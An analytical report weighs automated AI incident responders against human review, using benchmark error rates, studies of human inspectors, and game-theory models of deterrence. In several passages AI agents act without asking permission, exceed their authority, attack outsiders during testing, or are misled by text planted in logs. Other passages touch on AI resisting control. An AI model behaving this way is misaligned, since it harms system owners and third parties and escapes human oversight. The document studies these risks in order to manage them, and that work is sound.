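Acting before an irreversible step helps only if the responder recognises the attack and acts against the right target. In the server example, the monitor and the engineer each miss 10% of real threats, and the engineer wrongly approves 10% of false alarms. Tests of AI agents and decades of research on human inspectors provide error rates to compare with these assumptions, though few studies have measured machines and people on the same cases.

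### AI agents that respond to incidents

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models as incident responders in a simulated company. In each episode, an attacker starts with a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to send it out. Another language model chooses the attacker's moves within fixed rules. The defending model reads logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain text planted to mislead it. It can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. It has 15 steps, and the attack continues while it investigates.

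| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with a wrongful action | Actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 38% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 43% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took about three actions against harmless targets for every seven correct ones. Barnes concludes that the models detect threats well but lack restraint, and rates Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waits longest and makes the fewest mistakes.

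Sonnet's result looks less favorable once missed attacks are counted. Every episode contained a real attack, so Sonnet missed one in each of the 37.5% of episodes where it didn't act. It took a wrongful action in 72% of the episodes where it did act, within the other models' range of 70% to 83%. Over 40 episodes, GPT-5.2 acted in 15 more than Sonnet did, and took a wrongful action in 15 more. GPT-5.2 is therefore the better responder if an uncontained attack does more harm than the wrongful actions in one episode. OpenSec's score deliberately leaves out the harm from inaction.

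These percentages show how much unnecessary damage a model does during a real attack. They are not values of f, because no episode was harmless from start to finish. The sample is small, and the developers have since released newer models. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a small model on the task, but it still took a wrongful action in 70% of episodes and contained the right target in fewer than half.

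Later benchmarks cover newer models but measure different things. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on cleaning up after a break-in on realistic cloud servers. The models reliably found problems that an alert had flagged, but struggled to look for others and to remove the intruder completely. An incomplete clean-up lowers B, the loss that acting prevents, even when the model has the right target.

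*SIR-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring the model's two error rates. It tested an investigating agent on 794 cases based on 129 real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms, while human analysts typically reject 70% to 80%. If these rates held for the 1,089 alarms in the server example, the agent would correctly confirm 87 real attacks but mistake 266 false alarms for attacks, so three in four confirmed alarms would still be false.

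The human range suggests that the engineer would approve 20% to 30% of false alarms, not the 10% assumed so far. This changes the comparison with the monitor only slightly, and her miss rate still matters much more. At 25%, her review saves about $37 million in mistaken isolations instead of $45 million, and the break-even delay falls from 45 minutes to about 43.

### Review of every alert compared with automatic containment

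*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports one of the few direct comparisons, which comes from a simulation. A person reviewing every alert contained 32 of 73 attacks, and a language model acting automatically contained 17. The median times to containment were 28.7 minutes for the person and 8.9 minutes for the model.

Neither could have contained all 73, because the detectors that feed them raised alerts for only 39. Over the day and a half that the simulation scored, there were 114 alerts, 65 of them real. Multiplying the model's daily figures by 1.5 shows that it isolated the target in 24 cases, passed nine to a person and closed the other 81. Only 49 alerts were false, so at least 32 of those it closed concerned real attacks.

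The loss comparison has to include the attacks that nobody contained. D_H is the average damage done by the time the person contains an attack, and D_A is the same average under automatic containment.

Review: 32·D_H + 41·L

Automatic containment: 17·D_A + 56·L + the cost of wrongful actions

Automatic containment has the lower loss only if

32·D_H − 17·D_A > 15·L + the cost of wrongful actions

The minutes saved must therefore prevent more loss than 15 further attacks would cause in full. If the machine acts before any damage occurs, the average attack must have done at least 47% of its full damage by the time the person stops it.

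If damage grows as in the server example and every attack is contained at the median time, faster containment saves about $1.6 million in total, while the 15 extra attacks cost $150 million. The model's wrongful actions, two a day, add only $150,000 at $50,000 each. Automatic containment would break even if the damage doubled about every two minutes and 20 seconds instead of every five minutes.

The medians are a weak basis for this calculation, though. They cover different cases, 32 for the person and 17 for the model. If the model mostly contained the obvious attacks, the person might have been quick with those too. A median also doesn't show how long the longest waits were. The simulation drew the person's delays from a working-hours distribution, so some alerts may have waited overnight. Even with a median of 28.7 minutes, 15 of the 32 attacks could have run for more than 66 minutes,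 long enough for the full loss in the server example, which would make the two policies roughly equal.

The simulation also has about 49 attacks a day in an organisation of 200 people, far more than in reality. About 14 of the model's 16 daily actions were correct. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the model would take about one correct action a week and still make about two mistakes a day.

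Requiring 95% confidence before isolating a target, instead of 80%, reduced wrongful actions from 2 to 1.3 a day. Over the scored period, the stricter rule avoided one wrongful action but gave up two correct ones. It is worthwhile only if a mistaken isolation does more than twice as much harm as a correct one prevents.

A better change would be to limit which alerts the model may close. In another set of the study's runs, the most serious alerts went straight to a person, and the model could close others only if it was at least 90% confident. The detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached a person whatever the model decided. The model left at least one alert open for each of the remaining 25, so it lost none of them, and it cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. On three new runs, however, it lost four attacks.

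The complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but 17% of other types. An organisation that measures m_A only on known attacks could therefore badly underestimate it. Like Axelsson's figures, these results support limiting automatic action to known threats, although human reviewers can't help with an attack that never triggers an alert.

Training can also teach a model to close too many alerts. The study rewarded a small model with +1 for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to review. For a real attack, it received −1 for closing the alert and +0.5 for sending it to review. If p is the chance that the alert is real, then

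expected reward for closing = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

expected reward for review = 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore brings the higher reward whenever p is below 40%. For the order system, the monitor should dismiss an alarm without review only below about 1%. The small model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for unfamiliar types of attack before this training and between 43% and 86% afterwards, depending on the run. The reward may explain the increase, but the study could not confirm this, and a heavier penalty for closing alerts for real attacks gave mixed results.

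### When one mistake affects every machine

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which then could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because staff had to fix many machines by hand.

The outage occurred while the software was loading new detection data, and the software had not judged anything to be an attack. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, likewise cite the outage as an example of security software disrupting services, not of wrongful containment. It shows how large F can become when many machines run the same software, but not how often automated responders err.

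The server example treats each mistaken isolation as a separate event with a fixed cost. A faulty rule could isolate hundreds of machines at once, and the cost would rise faster than the number of machines. Suppose one engineer restores machines one at a time, taking ten minutes for each. If 100 go down together, they are out of service for more than eight hours on average, about 50 times as long as a machine isolated alone. An organisation can limit this risk by capping how many machines a responder may isolate in an hour without approval, and by trying new rules on a few machines first.

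Kang and colleagues describe a mistake that better detection alone would not prevent. A security agent sees software rename thousands of files on an important server, as ransomware does, and isolates the server. The software was carrying out an approved data migration that nobody had told the agent about. Under their proposal, an organisation would specify which machines an agent may act on, at what times and with which actions. The agent could advise but not act when its information about planned changes was missing or out of date. The proposal would also use records of past responses to estimate the probability that a qualified person could override an action in time.

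### Models ask less often when they act

Selective escalation depends on the model asking for help when it should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares models' judgments with their actions in 156 short scenarios about everyday tasks, such as deleting files, sending messages and making purchases. In the judging test, a model sees a proposed action and chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. In the acting test, it receives the same situation as a task and has to use simulated tools.

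All ten models asked the user less often when acting than when judging. On the same 48 scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in 4.2% of its tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. The acting test never mentioned permission and didn't show the proposed action, so the reason for the drop is unclear. The results suggest that measuring thresholds by asking a model whether it would escalate, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did, may overstate how often it will escalate while carrying out a task.

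Three computer-science students also labelled the scenarios. In the judging test, the models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of them would have acted. The students often disagreed with each other, so these percentages are not firm error rates.

In pairs of scenarios that differed in only one respect, making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes of a mistake lowered it by up to 65 points for one model and did not change it for another. The latter, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreed with the students most often overall. A model can therefore score well on average without responding to F, the quantity that should matter most to its decision.

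Three of the models chose correctly at least 97% of the time when written rules determined the correct answer. An explicit rule will probably give an organisation more reliable escalation than a general instruction to ask when unsure.

### People who look for rare threats

Human reviewers miss more threats when threats are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target in a series of images.

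People searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* discusses later studies of this low prevalence effect, which also appears in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and road scenes.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that experienced radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and notes that most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure comes from undercover tests in which the testers were trying to get items through, so rarity explains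 only part of it.

When targets become rare, people seem to look at fewer of the objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also seem to require more evidence before they report a target, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift in required evidence across many experiments, because targets appear in well under 1% of real cancer screenings and baggage checks.

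Requiring more evidence for rarer threats is partly reasonable. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% makes the required ratio 99 times higher. But the rule also multiplies by F/B, the cost of a mistaken isolation divided by the savings from a timely one. If those are $50,000 and $10 million, F/B is 0.005 and the required ratio at 1% prevalence is about 0.5, so the engineer should approve isolation even if the evidence points slightly towards a harmless event. A reviewer who accounts for rarity but not for these costs will dismiss too many real attacks.

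About 8.3% of the engineer's alarms are real, compared with one in 1,000 of all events. The 8.3% is the prevalence that matters for her review, and it is still low enough to be a concern. In laboratory searches, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or below. If she dismissed 30% of the 90 real alarms, the 27 missed attacks would cost $270 million, six times what her review saves on mistaken isolations. Her review would still be worthwhile for the order system, where a mistaken isolation costs $1 million, because it would save about $899 million on mistaken isolations. Reading security logs differs from searching images, so her actual miss rate could be higher or lower.

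Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve detection, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, though this also increased false alarms. A security team could do something similar with realistic drills. Adding 100 simulated attacks to the engineer's 1,089 alarms would raise the share that look real from 8% to 16% and cost about $20,000 in review time.

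### Long watches and machine advice

Attention also declines over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such experiments use brief signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A security alarm also stays until someone deals with it, so Mackworth's result is more relevant to staff who watch live activity for hours than to an engineer who responds to an alert.

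People tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and all had accurate instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong.

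Experience makes human reviewers less likely to err when an automated suggestion is wrong, but it doesn't eliminate these errors. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right one about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

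The least experienced radiologists made mistakes 80% of the time when the advice was wrong. This is evidence for the pessimistic case in the server example, where the engineer reads the monitor's summary and approves 80% of its false alarms. The engineer could reduce the bias by recording her own judgement before she sees the monitor's, though this takes time.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

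Many users now review AI agents' requests for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that the users were careless. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The users rejected 7%, which could include every dangerous request or none. Calculating their miss rate would require knowing which requests were dangerous. But a person who approves 13 requests for every one she rejects probably becomes less careful, like an inspector looking for rare targets.

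Anthropic built a classifier to take over many of these approvals and published its error rates. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 actions in which real agents had gone beyond what their users wanted. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five in six blocked actions would be harmless at these rates. That may be acceptable, because a blocked agent can often try a safer method, which keeps F low. The miss rate is a greater concern when an action could delete important data. In that case, a user would be the better safeguard if she caught more than 83% of dangerous requests, which is possible when requests are rare but unlikely when there are hundreds a day.

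Approval can also leave the agent's question unanswered. In Pochampally's acting test, the researchers answered every question the models asked the user with a simple yes. Of 227 questions, 120 asked only for permission, and the models then acted in 97.5% of those cases. The other 107 offered alternatives, asked about timing, or also requested information. When the question was about timing, the models acted only a third of the time. A reviewer who approves by habit may not notice that the agent has asked her to choose.

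### When the machine and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Human review before action can prevent a mistaken isolation only if the reviewer recognises the false alarm. A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much the review helps, because she could be right about most events and still agree with the automated responder whenever it is wrong.

Suppose the engineer, working alone, would mistake 1% of harmless events for attacks, the same rate as the monitor. If f is this rate and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of harmless events that both misjudge is

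f² + ρf(1 − f)

A correlation of zero means that the monitor's mistakes give no information about the reviewer's, and a correlation of one means that they always make the same mistakes. The table applies the formula to the monitor's 999 false alarms in 100,000 events.

| Correlation | False alarms she approves | Saving from her review, at $50,000 per mistaken isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $49 million |
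| 0.1 | 109 | $45 million |
| 0.5 | 504 | $25 million |
| 0.8 | 801 | $10 million |
| 1 | 999 | None |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes shared mistakes 11 times as common as if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.8, the reviewer prevents less loss than one missed attack causes, so she would do more harm than good by wrongly dismissing even one of the 90 real alarms.

A human reviewer's errors can correlate with the automated monitor's because of automation bias, in which the monitor's verdict influences the reviewer's. Their errors can also correlate because both rely on the same evidence, which an independent check avoids. Some cases are also hard for everyone, so even two reviewers who never communicate can err on the same ones.

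The detection rates for familiar and unfamiliar attacks illustrate the third source. Suppose an organisation has two detectors, either of which can stop an attack. Each catches 88% of familiar attacks and 17% of unfamiliar ones, and half of all attacks are unfamiliar, so each misses 47.5% of attacks overall. If their misses are independent within each type of attack, about 35% of attacks get past both, because both usually miss the unfamiliar ones. If their misses were independent across all attacks, only about 23% would get past both.

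The same could happen when one language model checks another, particularly if both learned from similar data. An organisation can test for this by collecting cases the first system got wrong and measuring how often the reviewer, human or machine, gets them right.

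## When attackers adapt or the automated responder is itself unsafe

The comparisons so far treated the base rate p, the false-positive rate f and the miss rate m as fixed, whether a person or an automated system acts on the alarm. That suits engine failures, which happen at the same rate whatever the crew plans to do, but intruders can respond to the defence. An intruder who expects automatic isolation may not attack, which lowers p. Another may trip the alarm on purpose to disrupt the company, which raises f.

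### Base rates that respond to the defence

The table gives total losses in the server example over 100,000 events, assuming each mistaken isolation costs $50,000 and an engineer answers in 20 minutes.

| Real attacks | Automatic isolation | Engineer's review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $150 million | $106 million |
| 10 | $60 million | $15 million |

Review costs less in both rows. But if intruders learn that the company isolates servers automatically, and nine in ten stay away, the company would face 10 attacks instead of the 100 it would face under review. Automatic isolation would then cost $60 million, compared with $106 million for review. Automation is cheaper whenever it deters more than about 44% of attacks, but the share it deters is hard to check because an attack that never happens leaves no record.

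Deterrence also makes past data misleading. After a period of automatic isolation, the company's records would show only 10 attacks, and at that rate the table favours review. If the company switched to review, the attackers could come back. *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) notes that decision theory assumes a firm's choices do not affect how fraudsters behave.

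Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, instead modeled intrusion as a game between a firm and its attackers. They found that an intrusion detector benefits the firm only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on what attackers gain and risk. The benefit comes from deterring attackers, not from better detection as such.

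*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) gives formulas for a game of this kind. Each user decides whether to attack the system, and the firm decides whom to investigate. An attacker gains g, and also pays a penalty k if the firm catches him. An investigation costs c and recovers s if there was an attack.

Without a detector, the share of users who attack settles at c/s. If fewer attacked, investigating would cost more than it recovered and the firm would stop, which would encourage more attacks. If more attacked, the firm would investigate everyone and attacking would no longer pay. With a detector, the share depends on whether the detection rate, 1 − m, reaches the critical value g/k:

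if 1 − m ≥ g/k, then p = c·f / [s(1 − m) − c(1 − m − f)]

if 1 − m < g/k, then p = c(1 − f) / [s·m + c(1 − m − f)]

The next table applies these formulas to the server monitor's three thresholds, assuming an attack does $40,000 of damage, an investigation costs $200 and recovers half the damage, and g is 80% of k.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of users who attack | Damage and investigation cost per user |
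|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 1% | $400 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 3.3% | $851 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 0.011% | $4.50 |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 0.10% | $41 |

At the high threshold, the monitor makes the firm worse off than having no monitor. Users still gain by attacking even if the firm investigates every alarm, so the firm also has to check some users who set off no alarm. Those users look safer than they would without the monitor, so the attack rate has to rise before checking them is worthwhile. At the low threshold, the monitor deters most attackers, but so many alarms are false that the attack rate is nine times as high as at the middle threshold.

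An earlier paper, *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002), also found conditions under which detection increases attacks. Firms with more to lose were more likely to benefit from a detector.

### Committing to a response in advance

Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, reply that ordinary decision analysis can handle many such cases. If the firm moves first and attackers see its choice, the analyst can set an attack rate for each option based on how attackers would respond, instead of using one fixed rate. The comparison of $60 million with $106 million uses this method.

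They also discuss a game that shows the value of moving first. A firm pays a worker unless it catches him shirking. Suppose the wage is $100, working costs the worker $50 in effort, and an inspection costs the firm $10. If both choose at the same time, the firm inspects half the time and the worker shirks 10% of the time. If the firm first commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, the worker never shirks.

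An automated responder can make this commitment more easily than a person can, because a machine that follows a fixed rule will keep responding to alarms even after a year without attacks. By then, an engineer has good reason to stop getting up for them, and an intruder may count on that.

The commitment deters only attackers who have something to lose. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume that people blocked by a firewall face no penalty, because firewalls routinely stop many attempts. Similarly, an anonymous intruder whom a responder only disconnects loses just his effort, so k may be so small that no detection rate reaches g/k.

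The firm also has to estimate g and k. In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) found that firms usually incur lower costs with game theory than with decision theory, but that game theory requires attackers' payoffs, which are hard to estimate. Decision theory uses an attack probability, which is easier to obtain, and it costs the same or less when both methods produce similar settings.

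Gruetzemacher extends deterrence to AI systems. He argues that credible containment would make an AI less certain that it could take control. He offers no data for this claim and assumes that the AI weighs its chances before acting.

### Provoked false alarms

An attacker who can't break into the servers may still be able to cause an outage by making the automated responder isolate them.

The cost of each mistaken isolation determines how many an attacker must provoke to cancel the gain from automatic action. When isolation costs $50,000, acting on every alarm gains $850 million per 100,000 events compared with ignoring them, so an attacker would have to provoke 17,000 isolations. For the order system, where a mistake costs $1 million, the strict threshold gains $600 million, so 600 provoked isolations would be enough, raising f from 0.1% to only 0.7%. An attacker can also choose the busiest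 day of the year, when an outage costs far more than the average F.

A cap on isolations per hour limits this damage. But an attacker could use up the cap with false alarms and then start the real attack, so the cap reduces false positives at the risk of more misses.

Attackers can also disrupt human review by provoking alarms. In the earlier queue example, raising the load from 3 to 5.4 alarms an hour lengthened the average time to a decision from 20 to 100 minutes. Provoked alarms therefore do harm mainly through F when the response is automated and mainly through D(t) when a human reviews them.

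Tests of automated defenders often leave this problem out. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) presents a defender that combines fixed rules with a language model, and tests it on two realistic networks against seven attack sequences. The simulated attacker tries another route when one fails. But the tests exclude attackers who change technique after studying the defender's behaviour, and attacks on the defender itself, so they don't estimate how far an adaptive attacker could raise f.

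The results do show how a fixed rule can keep repeating a response that fails. When an attacker kept returning with a stolen credential, the rules ended each session and the attacker started another, indefinitely. The language model had a record of the earlier failures and restricted the credential instead.

### A threshold calibrated on the MGM Resorts breach

In September 2023, intruders tricked the help desk of the casino company MGM Resorts into giving them access. MGM shut down its own systems by hand and lost more than $100 million. Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, used the case to set a threshold for automatic isolation:

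threshold = containment cost / (exploitability × expected loss) = $15 million / (0.739 × $92.58 million) = 0.219

The system isolates the network when the probability of an attack exceeds 21.9%, which is the action threshold F/(F + B). Isolation costs $15 million whether or not the attack is real, so F is $15 million and B is the $68.4 million of prevented loss minus that cost, or $53.4 million.

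| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Containment cost | $15 million | The estimated ransom that another casino company, Caesars Entertainment, paid in 2023 |
| Exploitability | 0.739 | A standard score for how easy a weakness is to exploit, divided by its maximum |
| Expected loss | $92.58 million a year | 10,000 simulation runs with loss ranges based on MGM |
| Chance of an active attack on a given day | 2% | Assumption |

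The first input is the weakest because it uses a ransom to stand in for the cost of isolating a network. MGM's losses suggest that a broad shutdown can cost far more. If isolation cost $68.4 million, the threshold would be 100% and the system would never act.

The formula also appears to count exploitability twice. The yearly figure of $92.58 million already includes the chance that an attack succeeds, and the formula multiplies it by that chance again. The loss ranges imply an average of about $113.5 million per successful breach. Using that average and counting exploitability once would lower the threshold to about 18%.

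The assumed 2% starting probability of an attack matters more. With a detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a 3% false-positive rate, one alert raises that probability to 38%, well above the threshold for acting. But the loss simulation assumes only about 1.14 attempts a year, or a 0.3% chance of one starting on a given day. Starting from 0.3%, the same alert raises the probability to only about 9%, which is too low for the system to act. The 2% and 0.3% figures are consistent only if each attempt stays active for about six days.

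Hossain and Calboreanu then simulated the system for 100 seconds. Security records arrived at 50 a second, and at 80 a second during an attack between seconds 35 and 75. The system isolated the network at second 58, or 23 seconds after the attack began. They also varied the inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Threshold | Reported response time |
|---|---|---|
| Containment cost of $5 million | 7.3% | 22 seconds |
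| Expected loss of $200 million | 10% | 28 seconds |
| Exploitability of 0.92 | 17.6% | 15 seconds |
| None | 21.9% | 23 seconds |
| Exploitability of 0.45 | 36% | 20 seconds |
| Containment cost of $35 million | 51.1% | 114 seconds |

A system can't take longer to cross a lower threshold than a higher one on the same data, so these times must come from runs with different random data or settings. They show that software can compute a decision in well under a minute in most of these cases, which few people doubted, but not that the decision would be correct.

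A field test would need real records, but the simulation's records were generated from random numbers, not taken from MGM. The MGM intruders started with a telephone call, which does not necessarily produce 60% more security records. The simulation also included only about a minute without an attack, far too short to measure false alarms that cost $15 million each. Hossain and Calboreanu leave live tests to future work.

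They describe the model as a game, but the attacker's payoff does not affect the 2% threshold, which stays the same however well the defence works. Deterrence also looks difficult. They assume that an attack costs between $50,000 and $250,000 and could bring in $15 million to $30 million, so the system would have to stop between 98% and 99.8% of attacks before a rational attacker gave up.

### Automated responders that react to each other

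Suppose a retailer and its supplier exchange orders all day, and each has an automated responder. When one isolates a server, connections to the other fail, and the other's monitor may take this for an attack. Let s be the number of mistaken isolations per week that a company would make on its own, and r the chance that an isolation by its partner triggers one of its own. If the retailer makes x mistaken isolations a week and the supplier makes y, then

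x = s_x + r_x·y and y = s_y + r_y·x

so that x = (s_x + r_x·s_y) / (1 − r_x·r_y)

In this invented example, s is 1 and r is 0.2 with a strict threshold, and s is 2 and r is 0.6 with a low one. Each isolation costs $50,000, and a low threshold prevents $180,000 a week of damage from real attacks. The table shows each company's weekly loss.

| | Supplier strict | Supplier low |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer strict** | $243,000 each | Retailer $260,000, supplier $148,000 |
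| **Retailer low** | Retailer $148,000, supplier $260,000 | $250,000 each |

If only the supplier lowers its threshold, the retailer's mistaken isolations rise from 1.25 to 1.59 a week. This costs the retailer $17,000 a week, which the supplier has no reason to count. Each company loses less with a low threshold, whatever the other does. But if both lower their thresholds, each makes five mistaken isolations a week and loses more than if neither had.

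The trap exists only if the low threshold prevents between about $170,000 and $188,000 of damage a week. If it prevents more, low thresholds are better for both companies, and if it prevents less, at least one should stay strict. But a company that lowers its threshold raises its partner's false-alarm cost in every case.

The number of isolations grows quickly as r rises. With r at 0.9 for both companies, each makes ten times as many mistaken isolations as it would alone. If each isolation triggered, on average, more than one at the partner, the chain would continue until there was little left to disconnect. Responders that react within a second could complete ten rounds in ten seconds, before an engineer at either company had read the first alert.

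Two defences can also conflict inside one organisation. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu show that a firewall and an intrusion detector may each be worthwhile alone but do harm together if the firm configures them poorly. A single firm can remove the conflict by choosing both settings together, but when the defences belong to separate companies, nobody sets both thresholds.

Gruetzemacher argues that such runaway interactions stop once something breaks the connection between the systems. In the example, the companies could limit each responder to isolating one server in response to a partner's outage until a person had reviewed the situation. They could also notify each other of deliberate isolations, which would lower r. An intruder could forge a notice to hide a real attack, so the notices would need protection against forgery.

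### The standing risk of delegated authority

A simple rule that isolates servers can do so by mistake, but it can't do anything else. A capable AI with the same access could exceed its instructions while pursuing its task, or an intruder could take control of it. This risk exists all year, even when there are no alarms.

Let q now stand for the chance per year that the responder takes a seriously harmful action outside its authority, and G for the resulting loss. Delegating to it is worthwhile only if

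(threats stopped per year) × D(t) − (extra wrongful actions per year) × F > q·G

Suppose the organisation examines 10,000 events a year. Ten are real attacks, and the automated responder and the engineer each catch nine. The responder makes about 90 more mistaken isolations than the engineer, and these extra isolations cost $4.5 million.

| Engineer's response time | Net saving from automation per year | Highest acceptable q if G is $100 million | Highest acceptable q if G is $1 billion |
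|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | $0.1 million | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50 minutes | $4.7 million | 4.7% | 0.47% |
| 1 hour | $32 million | 32% | 3.2% |

If damage grows exponentially, even a large standing risk increases the break-even delay only a little. With q at 1% and G at $1 billion, the delay rises from 45 to about 53 minutes. But when attacks are rarer, automation saves less while the standing risk stays the same. If the organisation examined only 1,000 events a year and one was an attack, the risk would still cost $10 million a year, more than automation could save however late the engineer arrived.

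Events in 2026 show that q is above zero for some AI agents. Boboila and colleagues cite the Hugging Face intrusion and three comparable incidents that Anthropic reported within days. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 targets, in which an AI system did 80% to 90% of the work under human direction. A capable system can therefore also do harm when someone else directs it.

These incidents can't be used to estimate q, because nobody has published how many agents worked for how long without an incident. Agents under test may also behave differently from a responder with a narrow task. The incidents are more useful for defining G. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of another company's test, so G has to include harm to outsiders as well as to the responder's owner.

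An organisation can't measure a small q from its own experience. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 years of operation without an incident to show that q is below 1%. A vendor with 300 customers could gather that much evidence in one year, but only if failures were independent across customers, which is unlikely if they all run the same model.

Limiting what the responder can do is more practical, because it reduces G even when q is unknown. Boboila and colleagues give their defender a fixed set of actions, some temporary, such as isolating a machine, and others permanent, such as deleting an account. An organisation could allow the AI only the temporary ones. Boboila and colleagues also conclude that no automated system can safely reset a network's main administrator account, because nobody can list in time all the places where other services depend on its password.

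It could also let fixed rules handle known attacks and give the AI authority only where it improves on them. In one BlueSTAR test, the rules alone lost all five assets they were protecting, while the version with a language model kept all five. On attacks the rules could already handle, adding the model did not worsen containment. The standing risk should therefore be weighed against only the additional attacks the AI stops. If it stops one more attack a year than the rules do, and that attack would have cost $10 million, the gain equals a standing risk of 1% times $1 billion.

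The formula assumes that q is independent of the alarm, which may be false if the threat is itself an AI. Gruetzemacher lists deploying another AI as a countermeasure among the mildest responses to a system that resists control. If both AIs run on the same model, whatever led one to exceed its authority could also affect the other. The responder would then be most likely to fail during the emergency it was installed for, which would raise both q and the miss rate m_A.
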